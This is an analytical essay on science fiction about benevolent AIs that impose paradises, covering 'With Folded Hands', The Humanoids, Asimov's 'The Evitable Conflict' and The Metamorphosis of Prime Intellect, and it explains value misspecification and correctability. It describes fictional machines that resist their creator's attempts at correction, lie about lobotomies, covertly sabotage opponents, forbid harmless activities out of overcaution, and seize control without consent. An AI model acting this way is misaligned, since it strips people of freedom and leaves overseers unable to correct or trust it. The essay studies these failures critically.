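# Fiction about AI-imposed paradises that fail their inhabitants

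## What these stories have in common and the terms needed to read them

An AI-imposed paradise, in science fiction, is a safe and comfortable world that a powerful machine provides for people who did not truly choose it or cannot leave. A famous early example is Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots guard people so closely that people have almost nothing left to do. Two later examples are Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, in which a central computer abolishes death and grants almost any wish, and *Friendship is Optimal*, a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, in which an AI persuades people to move permanently into a computer game. In contrast, the characters in "San Junipero" (2016), an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, choose their simulated afterlife.

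The machine in these stories is more powerful than any person or government that might oppose it, since its owners would switch off a weak one. Its makers sincerely gave it a benevolent goal. If they had wanted slaves, the story would be about tyranny. The resulting world has much of what people have long wanted from a utopia, often including an end to death. The inhabitants either were never asked whether they wanted to live there or can no longer leave. On the web page for his novel, Williams lists the evils that the best possible future would lack, such as war, famine and fear, and ends the list with "and nothing to do".

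### Hostile machines and human rulers

Most famous machines in fiction are enemies. Skynet, the military computer in the film *The Terminator* (1984), tries to exterminate humanity, and its victims have no doubt that they should fight it. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works about AI and sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

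| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
| Power over others | The machine turning against its makers |

Skynet belongs in the bottom row. The paradise stories draw on the other three rows, and in them the hope and the fear tend to come true together. The machine does all the work, so nobody is needed. Because each step it takes looks like a favour, people find it hard to resist.

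Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) resembles these stories in that its citizens are healthy, entertained and mostly content, but human officials run its World State. One of them, the Controller Mustapha Mond, knows what his society has given up in art, science and religion. In a long argument with a dissenter, he defends the exchange because it produced the stability he wanted. In the AI stories, nobody wanted the result, often not even the person who built the machine, and there is no human ruler who could reconsider it.

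### Objective, optimizer, constraint

A navigation app shows how a kind goal can produce an unkind result. Its makers want to help drivers, so they tell it to find the route with the shortest travel time. That instruction is the app's *objective*, the written version of what its makers built it to bring about. The app is an *optimizer*, a system that searches for whatever actions best achieve its objective. If the main road takes 20 minutes and a lane past a primary school takes 19, the app sends everyone down the lane.

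The app is working as designed. Drivers want to save time, but they also care about the children on the lane and the people who live there, and the number of minutes doesn't measure that. This is called *value misspecification*, which means giving an AI a goal that differs from what people value, so that pursuing it well does harm. The makers can add a *constraint*, a rule limiting how the AI may pursue its objective, such as a ban on streets with a school. The app will then pick the fastest remaining route, which may run past a hospital.

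The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in a passage quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022). If a situation has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the optimizer will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The app's objective ignores the number of cars outside the school, so the app will send ten cars or ten thousand to save one minute per trip. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same idea mathematically. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the AI's objective covers only *J* of them. Because resources are limited, improving the attributes in the objective can worsen the ones left out.

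How much harm follows depends on how good the optimizer is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the catastrophic cases come from extraordinary competence. In its example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would do everything in its power to reach it, and the resulting world "may look nothing like the world as we know it". The machines in the paradise stories resemble the superintelligent robot, although their goals are far from arbitrary. Their makers got most of the goal right, which is why the places the machines create are pleasant at all.

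Misspecification is only one way an AI can do unintended harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from failures of learning, where the system never learns the behaviour its makers wanted, and failures of execution, where it performs the task badly. The distinction also matters in fiction, because a story about a machine that breaks down has a different lesson from a story about one that works.

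Drivers can also ignore the app and stay on the main road, and its makers can release a new version next week. In these stories, one or both of those remedies are unavailable.

### The Three Laws and the inaction clause

Several of the plots turn on a set of rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in full in his story "Runaround" (1942). Asimov later recalled that when he began writing, in 1940, the robot that destroys its creator was one of the stock plots of the field. He wanted robots with safeguards, as any other tool has. His Three Laws of Robotics run as follows:

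1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, except where those orders would conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

A robot can obey the First Law's ban on injuring people by standing still, but that isn't enough to obey the law's second half, which readers call the *inaction clause*. This clause makes the robot answerable for what happens to people, whatever the cause. Marklund and colleagues call objectives deontological if they judge an agent's actions directly and consequentialist if they judge outcomes. In those terms, the ban on injuring people is deontological, while the inaction clause comes close to a consequentialist goal, even though it appears in what looks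 like a list of prohibitions.

Asimov had a good reason for including the First Law's rule that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm: a robot that would watch a child drown isn't safe. He was thinking of Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which mocks people who obey only the letter of the commandments: "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive".

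Asimov also saw that the First Law's inaction clause could make robots interfere too much. In "Little Lost Robot", people work near low doses of radiation that will not hurt them if they leave in time. The robots beside them keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. So the engineers build some robots with only the first half of the law, which forbids injuring a human. The roboticist Susan Calvin objects that such a robot could kill a man by dropping a heavy weight over him, knowing it could catch the weight, and then deciding not to. The drop itself would not break the law, because the robot could still prevent the injury, and the law would no longer require it to do so.

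In Asimov's early stories the inaction clause does limited damage because the robots can prevent only nearby harm, for example by lifting a fallen beam. A machine that can detect every illness and accident on Earth would have to run the planet to fulfill the same duty. Obedience ranks second in the Laws, so the machine must refuse an order to stop if stopping would let someone come to harm. Williamson's robots have a *Prime Directive*, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", in which "guard" has the same effect as the inaction clause. Williams gave his computer Asimov's Laws themselves, and the novel's jacket text explains that the computer's inventor had not realized "how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive".

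### Four questions to ask of each story

The plots differ a good deal, and it helps to put the same questions to all of them.

1. **What did its makers tell the AI to do?** The exact wording counts, since a capable optimizer will act on the wording.
2. **What did they leave out?** This may be a good that nobody listed, such as freedom or useful work, or a word like "harm" or "human" with its boundary in the wrong place.
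3. **Could people refuse?** They might refuse at the start, or they might have *exit*, a real ability to leave the paradise later or to end their life in it. A yes means little if the AI has first carried out *preference change*, altering what people want so that they are satisfied with what they get.
4. **Could anyone correct it?** *Correction* is the ability of people to stop the AI or change its objective after it has started.

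The fourth question affects all the others, because any mistake is survivable if someone can correct it afterwards. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a set of notes on his own novel, Williams says his inventor's "real failure" was building a machine that would not let him fix what was wrong.

### "The Machine Stops", a forerunner

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), all of civilized humanity lives underground. Each person lives alone in a hexagonal room with buttons for food, music, clothing and hot baths, and talks to thousands of acquaintances through a glowing plate. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, is content with this life, but her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, is not.

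Forster never states an objective for the Machine. Its builders wanted comfort, and people consult a manual, the Book of the Machine, to learn which button to press in any situation. The builders left out nearly everything to do with the body. People no longer touch one another. Officials examine infants at birth and destroy those likely to grow strong, because they believe an athlete would never be happy in such a life. Even beds come in one size, because a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine.

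At first, people can in theory refuse life underground, since anyone may visit the surface with a respirator and an Egression-permit. Kuno finds his own way up an old ventilation shaft, but the Mending Apparatus, a swarm of long white worms that repairs the tunnels, drags him back. The ruling Central Committee then threatens him with Homelessness, which means exposure to the outer air and death, for finding his own way out. Some years later the Committee abolishes respirators, and hardly anyone minds. People cannot freely choose death either. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a bad lecture, but the Machine refuses because the death rate may not exceed the birth rate. Most people would not leave even if they could, because they believe nothing can live on the surface. Kuno saw a woman living there, but when he tells his mother, she concludes that he is mad.

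Correction fails more gradually, as Forster shows. "We created the Machine, to do our will," Kuno tells Vashti, "but we cannot make it do our will now." The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago, and each of their successors knows one part. When the music develops a gasping noise, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which accepts no personal complaints. Then the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Meanwhile people get used to the noise, mouldy fruit and stinking bath water, and Vashti comes to hear the gasps as part of the melody. Their preferences change without anyone planning it.

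Still, the story is only a forerunner of the genre. The Machine has no clear mind or purpose of its own, and a human committee announces the decisions, though Forster insists that the committee only yields to pressures nobody can trace. The paradise also fails because the Machine breaks down, which cuts off the air and light and kills the people underground. In later stories, the machines keep working.

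### From Williamson to "San Junipero"

Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947 and expanded the idea into a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949). He wrote the novelette just after the atomic bombings of Japan, thinking that technologies developed with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. His notes described the theme as a perfect machine that "would prove to be perfectly destructive", which is the argument about competence, made decades before anyone expressed it mathematically.

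Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. In between, Williams says in his notes, a number of people had begun planning seriously for the kind of event he had invented. They called it the Singularity, the moment when a smarter-than-human AI suddenly transforms what is possible. Fiction writers and theorists were now following each other's work, and Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) came out of that exchange. Iceman announced the novella on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long interest in the dangers of advanced AI, calling it "a story about an optimizer" and thanking the forum's members for helping to edit it. The AI's objective is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies" because, according to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro had commissioned a game based on *My Little Pony*. The novella also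 features *uploading*, copying a person's mind into a computer, where it lives on in a simulated world. Other fans wrote enough stories in the same setting for a small press to publish an anthology, which it announced in *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021).

This close contact makes the later stories more exact about mechanisms but weaker as independent evidence for the theory, because an author who starts from the idea of a misspecified optimizer will naturally write a plot that includes one.

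Charlie Brooker took the idea for the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero", which Netflix released on 21 October 2016, partly from nostalgia therapy, in which elderly people surround themselves with the music and fashions of their youth. He first planned an unhappy ending but changed it, partly to show that the series could be hopeful about technology. The episode has uploading and a pleasant simulated world, but no ruling AI with an objective to fulfil. The old and the dying visit for a few hours a week before they decide whether to stay.

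## Protection without freedom in "With Folded Hands" and The Humanoids

Visitors to San Junipero can try it before deciding whether to stay. The people in "With Folded Hands" also get a free trial of the robots' service, but by the time they want to end it, the robots run the bank, the police and the courts.

*Astounding Science Fiction* (1947) printed the novelette under a warning that to protect mankind was to destroy it. Moskowitz (1966) reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time* and described what the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, asked of his writers, which included showing how inventions would change people's everyday behaviour. Williamson's story has plenty of this. Its hero, Underhill, sells household robots in the small town of Two Rivers and is behind on his bank loans.

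### The humanoids arrive as a business

Underhill's androids are big, clumsy machines that need every order repeated slowly. Walking home one afternoon, Underhill finds a shop that was not there the week before. Its sign advertises the Humanoid Institute and uses the Prime Directive as a slogan. The shop has no human staff. A small black humanoid greets him by name, gives him a brochure and offers to demonstrate its service at his home for free.

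The next morning another humanoid is waiting in his office with a legal form for Underhill to sign, which would give his property to the Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill says he prefers to run his own business and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, since people no longer need to care for themselves. It suggests that he consult his lawyer.

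The pressure that follows is mostly commercial. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid told him he no longer has to work. A customer wants a refund for an android. After the humanoids make a very large deposit at the bank, it stops lending to Underhill. When he drives distractedly into cross traffic, a humanoid temporarily helping the police stops him. It explains, without fining him, that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

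At home Underhill finds that his wife, Aurora, has accepted the free trial. The humanoid has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson and done Aurora's hair. Underhill orders it out, and it answers that it cannot leave unless Mrs Underhill asks. Aurora could still send it away at this stage, but she is delighted with it. Later he finds her in tears, asking whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. The one at his elbow replies that its function is to serve all men, forever.

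Underhill refuses to sign the form, but his refusal makes no difference. The bankruptcy case goes quickly because all the judges and attorneys have humanoid assistants, and soon a humanoid on a bulldozer is pushing in the walls of his showroom. The humanoids had told him at the start that the form was "merely a legal formality". They ask for signatures because they have found that this is the most efficient way to take over private businesses. The Prime Directive doesn't require anyone's agreement, so they go ahead without it when someone refuses.

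### What they forbid

Once the humanoids are in the house, they begin to remove its dangers. Their reasons are all of the same kind:

| What people may no longer do | The reason |
|---|---|
| Drive a car | Human drivers endanger life |
| Cook | Stoves are hot and knives are sharp |
| Run a bath | Someone might drown, perhaps on purpose |
| Open a window | Someone might fall or jump |
| Eat sweets | Even slight overweight shortens life |
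| Read novels | They describe unhappy people in dangerous situations |
| Do scientific research | Laboratories can produce new dangers |
| Kill themselves | Suicide contradicts the Prime Directive |

These reasons are all true. People do drown in baths, and sugar does make them fat. But the humanoids weigh nothing against the danger, so a risk of one in a million is enough for them to forbid something. When they confiscate his son's darts, Underhill sarcastically suggests wooden blocks instead. The humanoid takes him seriously and refuses, saying that wooden blocks are dangerously hard and can give a child splinters, but it offers plastic ones.

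The humanoids also do harm without banning anything. Underhill's daughter Gay has always wanted to be a great musician, and she is free to play the violin. She gives it up because she realises that, however long she practises, she will never play as well as her new humanoid teachers. Scholarship has died out on other planets in a similar way, because the humanoids can answer any question. If the humanoids had been persuaded to tolerate more risk, Aurora would have had her kitchen back, but Gay would still have given up the violin, because these losses come more from the word "serve" in the Prime Directive than from the word "guard".

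### Ten units of effort

A small calculation shows how much people lose when a machine pursues safety alone. Suppose that the humanoids have 10 units of effort to divide between people's safety, *S*, and their freedom, *F*, and that the value to people is √*S* + √*F*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before it, so a second unit of safety adds much more than a tenth.

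Splitting the 10 units evenly gives the highest possible total, √5 + √5, or about 4.47. An optimizer that counts only *S* puts all 10 units into safety, which gives √10 + √0, or about 3.16. People are then as safe as possible but nearly 30 per cent worse off than with an even split.

| Safety | Freedom | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
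| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Most of the loss comes from giving up the last unit of freedom. People lose 0.47 in going from an even split to 9 units of safety and 1 of freedom. They lose another 0.84 when the last unit is moved, because it adds only 0.16 in safety and they lose the whole value of their remaining freedom. A less thorough guardian would have stopped somewhere in the middle of the table, and people would have grumbled and carried on. Sledge, who wrote the Prime Directive, tells Underhill that he "had never meant it to be applied so thoroughly."

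The result depends on several assumptions. One is that safety and freedom compete for a fixed budget. This is a simplification, since letting Aurora cook takes no effort, but almost every activity the humanoids could permit carries some risk. Another is diminishing returns. If people valued plain *S* + *F*, every split would give 10 and neglecting freedom would not lower the total. The result also assumes equal weights. For people who care three times as much about safety, so that their true value is 3√*S* + √*F*, the best split is 9 and 1. It gives them 10, only slightly more than the 9.49 they get from pure safety.

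The assumption that matters most to the story is that the two goods add up, so enough safety can make up for having no freedom. With 20 units instead of 10, the safety-only optimizer produces √20, or 4.47, the same as the best split of 10 units. The humanoids bring immense new resources, so in this model they might leave people better off than before they came. But Sledge, after touring a planet under their care, says he found something worse than war, crime, want and death. To match his view, the formula would have to multiply the two goods, as in √(*S* × *F*), so that any amount of safety is worth nothing without some freedom.

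Readers can doubt Sledge's judgment, since war had killed nearly everyone on his own planet, and some of the dead might have preferred a dull life under the humanoids' watch. The calculation shows that leaving freedom out of the objective deprives people of value they could have had. Whether the new world is worse than the old one depends on how bad the old one was and whether safety can replace freedom at all.

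### Why Sledge cannot change the Prime Directive

Sledge is a sick old man who rents the shabby apartment over the Underhills' garage. Sixty years earlier he taught physics on the planet Wing IV. His theoretical work led to a new kind of weapon, and a war fought with it destroyed most life there. Half mad with guilt, he set out to build robots that would clear up the ruins and that nobody could use for war or crime. Some politicians and soldiers wanted robots without that restriction, so he fled to an island continent where everyone was dead and worked there alone.

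Sledge thought the worst fault of his early machines was that each had its own mind, so people could tamper with them one by one. He therefore made the humanoids the limbs and senses of one great brain, the Central, and designed it to protect itself and its Directive from all human interference. This was a sensible defence against the generals he feared, but it also meant that nobody could correct the Directive if he had made a mistake in writing it. He did not consider that possibility until a man came to kill him.

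The man had crossed mountains and burning lava to reach Sledge's office, and said he wanted to set men free. The humanoids overpowered him and took him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he was smiling in bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids, because they existed to make men happy. He no longer remembered trying to kill anyone. Sledge, who had supposed that nearly everyone was grateful, learned from the humanoids that many other people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Prime Directive.

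Sledge, the humanoids' inventor, went to the Central to rewrite the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose and take the consequences. But the whole system of relays was based on the Directive, so he could not simply switch it off, and the humanoids would not let him near the important relays. He had given himself an immunity that should have kept them from touching him, entering a room he was in or interfering with his freedom of action unless he asked. They ignored it, put him on a ship and told him never to return.

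The immunity is a well-chosen constraint because it protects a person's freedom of action, which the Prime Directive leaves out. In the table above, a rule reserving even one unit for freedom would raise the total from 3.16 to 4.00. But Sledge wrote such a rule only for himself, and he ranked it below the goal it was supposed to limit. The order to "obey" failed to protect him for much the same reason. The humanoids obey many small requests, but they treat an attempt to change the Directive as a danger to everyone it protects. Theorists have since argued that most goals would give a capable machine a similar reason to resist correction.

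By coincidence, the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* opens with an editorial titled "Too Perfect Plastic" about Teflon, then a new material. Nothing dissolved or softened it, which made it excellent for pipes and seals but very hard to shape.

### The failed attack and the operation

In exile, Sledge tries three times to return to Wing IV with weapons, but patrol ships turn him back. He also publishes his physics on several planets, hoping that people there will learn to defend themselves, but the humanoids always arrive too soon. Because the knowledge is dangerous, the people who acquire it need more protection than anyone under the Prime Directive.

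By the time Sledge reaches Two Rivers, he has one last plan. On the kitchen table he is building a device to send a beam to Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and start a nuclear reaction in the planet's seas. This would destroy the Central and stop every humanoid. He thinks the humanoids can't anticipate the plan because they never invent anything, though they apply what they know perfectly. Underhill, who trained as an engineer, smuggles tools out of his basement and makes the aiming mechanism. At home he pretends to be getting used to the humanoids.

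When the device is ready, Sledge aims it and asks Underhill to watch the robots building a palace across the alley. They go on building. Then one of them breaks the lock, walks in and disconnects the machine. It explains that the humanoids learned about screens from the equipment of the man who tried to kill Sledge, and have since shielded the Central. They had known about the device all along and let him finish it because the heavy metals that fuel their power plants will eventually run out, and his reaction will supply them with unlimited energy.

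So each act of resistance has made the humanoids stronger. The first gave them a shield and the second a source of power, and neither affected their goal.

The humanoids had ignored Sledge's immunity when it would have allowed him to stop them, but with that danger over, they observe it again. When he collapses and struggles for breath, the humanoid stands by without helping, even though he may die. Underhill has to ask, on his own behalf, for it to call a doctor. Sledge gets treatment only when he whispers that he gives up his exemption and accepts the humanoids' total service.

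The next day Underhill visits Sledge in hospital and finds him looking pink and healthy, with the back of his head in bandages. A humanoid says a benign brain tumour had made Sledge imagine that he invented the humanoids and disliked the Prime Directive. Sledge finds this mildly interesting and remarks that the humanoids are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them.

Underhill knows there was no tumour. The humanoids have removed Sledge's memory and his scientific knowledge, and they have lied about it. The Prime Directive doesn't mention honesty either, and a lie that keeps people contented serves its purpose. The humanoid driving Underhill home notices that he is shaking and asks what is wrong. He says that he has just found out how happy he is, and adds, "You won't have to operate on me." The story ends with his hands folded on his knees.

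If asked whether they were happy in Two Rivers, Aurora would say yes in the first week and mean it. Sledge would say yes because of the operation, and Underhill because he was afraid of having one. An optimizer that relies on what people report would count all three answers equally, and the operation is the most reliable way to get a yes.

### The novel and the drug for unhappy people

*The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949) moves the idea to another planet some ninety years later, where war is about to break out. A trusted aide to the president removes his disguise in front of the government and reveals that he is a humanoid. He says the humanoids have been preparing for this crisis for ten years, that their ships are already close, and that they will end war, poverty and crime. When the defence minister worries about how the workers will vote, the humanoid answers that "there will be no class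 of toilers, because there will be no toil". In return, the humanoids want open spaceports, authority to monitor communications and, on an agreed date, the surrender of every weapon on the planet.

The humanoids have a stronger case in *The Humanoids* than in "With Folded Hands." In the novelette they take over Two Rivers, an ordinary small town where people have bank loans and sagging screen doors. In the novel they offer to prevent a war between powers whose weapons can wreck planets, and a sensible government might accept even if it knew its people would lose their freedom.

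The humanoids shut down the research of Clay Forester, a physicist who has been running a secret weapons project, because they consider it too dangerous. When his wife, Ruth, complains that she is bored, they give her a drug called euphoride, which wipes out much of her mind and leaves her placid. Schlock Value's blog review *The Humanoids* (2021) compares the drug to the lobotomies in the earlier story and expresses some surprise that its effects seem to be reversible.

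Ruth has not attacked anyone or tried to change the Prime Directive. Her only symptom is boredom, which the humanoids caused by taking away everything she might have done. Her treatment is a plain case of preference change. In the calculation above, people with 10 units of safety and no freedom were 1.31 short of the best total they could have had. The humanoids could close that gap by giving some freedom back, or by altering people to value only √*S*, which would make 3.16 the highest possible total. Ruth has gained no safety or freedom, but she no longer wants the freedom she lacks.

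The drug also removes boredom, the last warning to people and their caretakers that some need is going unmet. Treating boredom as a disease makes sense only if the care is already perfect, as the humanoids assume it is.

### Two readings of Forester's conversion

Forester joins a small band of psychic rebels led by Mark White. One of them, a girl named Jane Carter, can move instantly from planet to planet. With her help, he tries but fails to reach the brain on Wing IV and change the Prime Directive. Meanwhile, Forester's former clerk, Frank Ironsmith, is helping the humanoids complete a second brain that will master psychic forces too. The old inventor, whom the novel calls Mansfield, turns up in good health and kindly explains why Forester is mistaken. Forester isn't persuaded, so the humanoids treat him against his will. He wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist. White, once the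 fiercest rebel, is now as enthusiastic as he is.

A reader's review, Worlds Without End's *The Humanoids*, says that Forester may have had an awakening and seen that his hatred of the humanoids was a delusion, or that they may have brainwashed him.

Several details in the plot support the awakening. The inventor, a broken exile in the novelette, is now a calm old man who defends his creation. Ironsmith sides with the humanoids without any treatment. Ruth leaves Forester for Ironsmith after recovering her mind and judgment. Forester finds that his new psychic powers will not work for hateful or destructive ends, which suggests that something was wrong with his cause.

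On the other side, Forester never agreed to the treatment, and he gave up his objections only after the humanoids had worked on his mind. In "With Folded Hands," a man has the same cheerful change of heart after the humanoids operate on his brain.

Forester's approval isn't evidence that the humanoids' world is good, because if the treatment makes everyone approve, he would praise that world even if it were terrible. The testimony of untreated people is worth more. That makes Ironsmith the best witness for the humanoids, although they allow him liberties that they refuse to other people. Ruth's recovery matters for a similar reason. Once a reversible drug wears off, the patient can say with a clear head whether she wants to go back on it, which is impossible after surgery like Sledge's.

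Williamson meant the ending to be tragic. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he had planned for the humanoids to acquire psychic powers and use them to brainwash humanity completely. The last pages would then show the world through the eyes of people who only thought they were happy. Campbell influenced the ending by suggesting that Williamson read about the experiments in telepathy and similar subjects at Duke University, which Campbell was keen on. Williamson came to regard the published ending as ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He said he saw reviews in perhaps 50 newspapers, and no two reviewers had read it in the same way. McCaffery himself assumed, in one of his questions, that psychic powers defeat the robots. Williamson tried an alternative in a sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

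Williamson's intention supports the brainwashing reading, but the ending he wrote can still be read as happy. This may be because a story told from inside a successfully altered mind will sound as if it ends happily, and the author can't correct the narrator without spoiling the effect. "With Folded Hands" avoids the problem by leaving Underhill's mind unaltered, so he is still frightened at the end.

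### The crib and the scorpions

Williamson traced the strong feeling in these stories to his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid that someone would kidnap him, or that a scorpion would sting him or a mountain lion carry him off. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it long after he needed to be out on the floor, which was mud and had scorpions on it. He told McCaffery that the experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", and with frustration at being held back by people he could not hate because he loved them.

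He made this connection only when he looked back at the story much later, so it is an interpretation rather than a record of his thinking in 1947. His conscious starting point was an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion was unaffected by gravity, heat or radiation. It struck him how inferior people were to such a machine.

Still, the crib is a useful comparison, because his mother was right about the scorpions. Most people would accept that a baby may need a crib, but they would expect his parents to take him out as he grows stronger and learns what to avoid. The humanoids' protection never ends. Nobody in their care becomes competent enough to do without it, and because the humanoids take away every chance to practise, people become less competent over time.

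When McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for anything protective that becomes constricting, even a seat belt, Williamson agreed and said that the conflict between the individual and society would always exist. But he did not conclude that protection is bad in itself. He thought that every society must limit what its members do, and that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

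### Asimov's machines and Susan Calvin's approval

Three years after "With Folded Hands", the same magazine published Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which machines quietly take charge of humanity and a sympathetic character is glad of it. The story is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines manage the economies of the Earth's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried because the Machines have begun to make small mistakes, which shouldn't be possible. He notices that the mistakes tend to hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. He suspects that its members are trying to discredit the Machines by disobeying their instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement.

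Susan Calvin, the roboticist who objected in "Little Lost Robot" to removing the inaction clause, argues instead that the mistakes are deliberate. In her view, the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole, which they may neither harm nor, through inaction, allow to come to harm. Because humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines, they protect themselves by making a few of their opponents lose some money or influence. They keep this secret because people would be angry and resist.

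Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that people never had a say, because economic forces, climate and war always decided what became of them, and nobody understood those forces well enough to control them. The Machines do, so for the first time the great conflicts of history are avoidable, or "evitable".

In both stories, machines with a duty to prevent harm take control without asking, deceive people about it and put themselves beyond correction. Sledge thinks the outcome is worse than death, while Calvin welcomes it. The most important difference is whom the machines protect. The humanoids have to guard every individual from every harm, so they watch every staircase and every box of sweets. The Machines guard humanity as a whole, which only requires them to keep the economy steady and maintain peace, so they can leave Aurora's stove alone.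 They also accept harm to a few opponents, which the humanoids would have to prevent, because humanity benefits overall. In Williams's novel, Prime Intellect applies the inaction clause to individuals, so its rule is closer to the humanoids'.

Because of this difference, Calvin's reply to Byerley would not answer Gay or Aurora. Her reply works, to the extent that it does, because the Machines took over something ordinary people never controlled. No factory worker decided when a depression would begin. The humanoids took over choices that people did make, such as whether to cook dinner or learn the violin. In terms of the ten units, the Machines may have left the world at 8 and 2, where the loss is small, while the humanoids went to 10 and 0.

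Some of the contrast, however, comes from viewpoint. Williamson tells his story through a man who loses his business and watches his family sink into despair. Asimov's story consists largely of conversations between high officials, and the opponents whose careers the Machines have damaged hardly get to speak. The Machines would look more sinister if one of those opponents told the story, and the humanoids would look somewhat better in a planetary health ministry's report on accidents and life expectancy.

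Calvin's approval also depends on the Machines being right about what is good for humanity, and she has no way to check. The humanoids announce their purpose on a sign in the shop window, and their victims can see what they have lost, at least until the operation. The Machines, however, hide what they are doing. If they had misjudged what counts as "harm to humanity", the first evidence might be a few small errors in the economic figures, like the ones that brought Byerley to Calvin.

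## How the Three Laws go wrong in The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Asimov's Machines hide their reasons, and Calvin has to infer them from small errors in economic figures. In Roger Williams's novel, Lawrence, who built the computer Prime Intellect, can read its reasoning directly on a screen. The display shows, to three decimal places, how close Prime Intellect is to acting, but for nearly six hundred years Lawrence can do nothing except read it.

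Williams warns that the novel contains extreme sex and violence. Its other main character, Caroline Hubert, is 106 years old and dying of cancer when Prime Intellect finds her.

### Lawrence's early machines

Prime Intellect is the last in a series of computers that Lawrence calls Intellects. Each one runs on a Global Association Table, a web of concepts and links that the machine writes as it learns. Lawrence can inspect the table with a program called the Debugger, but he has to pick an entry and ask the computer what it means. Williams compares this to a neurosurgeon stimulating a single neuron and asking the patient what comes to mind.

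At a public demonstration, a reporter questions Intellect 39 about the Three Laws. The reporter asks whether, if Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile out, it would save the murderer because it would be more likely to succeed. It says yes. Asked whether it would turn itself off if someone told it to, it says it would have to if the person had the authority, but nobody asks what it would do if turning itself off would lead to someone's death.

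Lawrence keeps the source code secret because he doesn't want the military to remove the Laws and use his machines to guide missiles. He also counts on the table being too tangled for anyone to separate out the Laws. Without them, an Intellect probably couldn't speak English or reason. Sledge made the Prime Directive tamper-proof for the same reason, and both inventors have trouble changing their own work. Lawrence later tells two military visitors that he couldn't remove the First Law without redoing ten years of work.

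ChipTec, a chip manufacturer, pays for Prime Intellect, whose processors communicate through the "Correlation Effect", a fictional physical effect that sends signals between two points without crossing the space between them. Within weeks of the launch, a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, and Prime Intellect refuses to appear on a live stage with Lawrence again. When Lawrence orders it to, it says it cannot. He finds this annoying but also very good, since the First Law is overriding the Second exactly as he designed it to. He considers using the Debugger to delete the link between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine to do it.

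### Three rules and a dying patient

ChipTec's managers want a product they can sell to the military. When Lawrence refuses to give up the code, they plan to close the project within two months. Prime Intellect looks for a discovery valuable enough to save Lawrence's job and its own existence. Lawrence shows it classified test data on the Correlation Effect, and in less than a minute it works out a new theory of physics that lets it move and reshape matter at a distance. It makes a briefcase float, then transports Mitchell, one of the military visitors, to another building without asking him, and announces that it will explore the nearby terrain.

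Lawrence thinks for several minutes, then opens the Debugger and tries to add three rules. Each would classify a certain kind of act as a First Law violation of "severity two". Only directly causing a death, which is severity one, is more serious.

| What the rule forbids | Allowed with the person's permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a human being's position, composition or any other characteristic | Yes | Accepted |
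| Interpreting the contents of a human being's mind to understand or predict behaviour | No | Accepted |
| Using any technology to manipulate a human being's environment | Yes | Rejected |

The Debugger shows that the rejection was caused by an existing conflict with the First Law. Lawrence checks further and sees that Prime Intellect is already doing something under an enormous First Law compulsion, and he remembers that there is a hospital less than two kilometres away.

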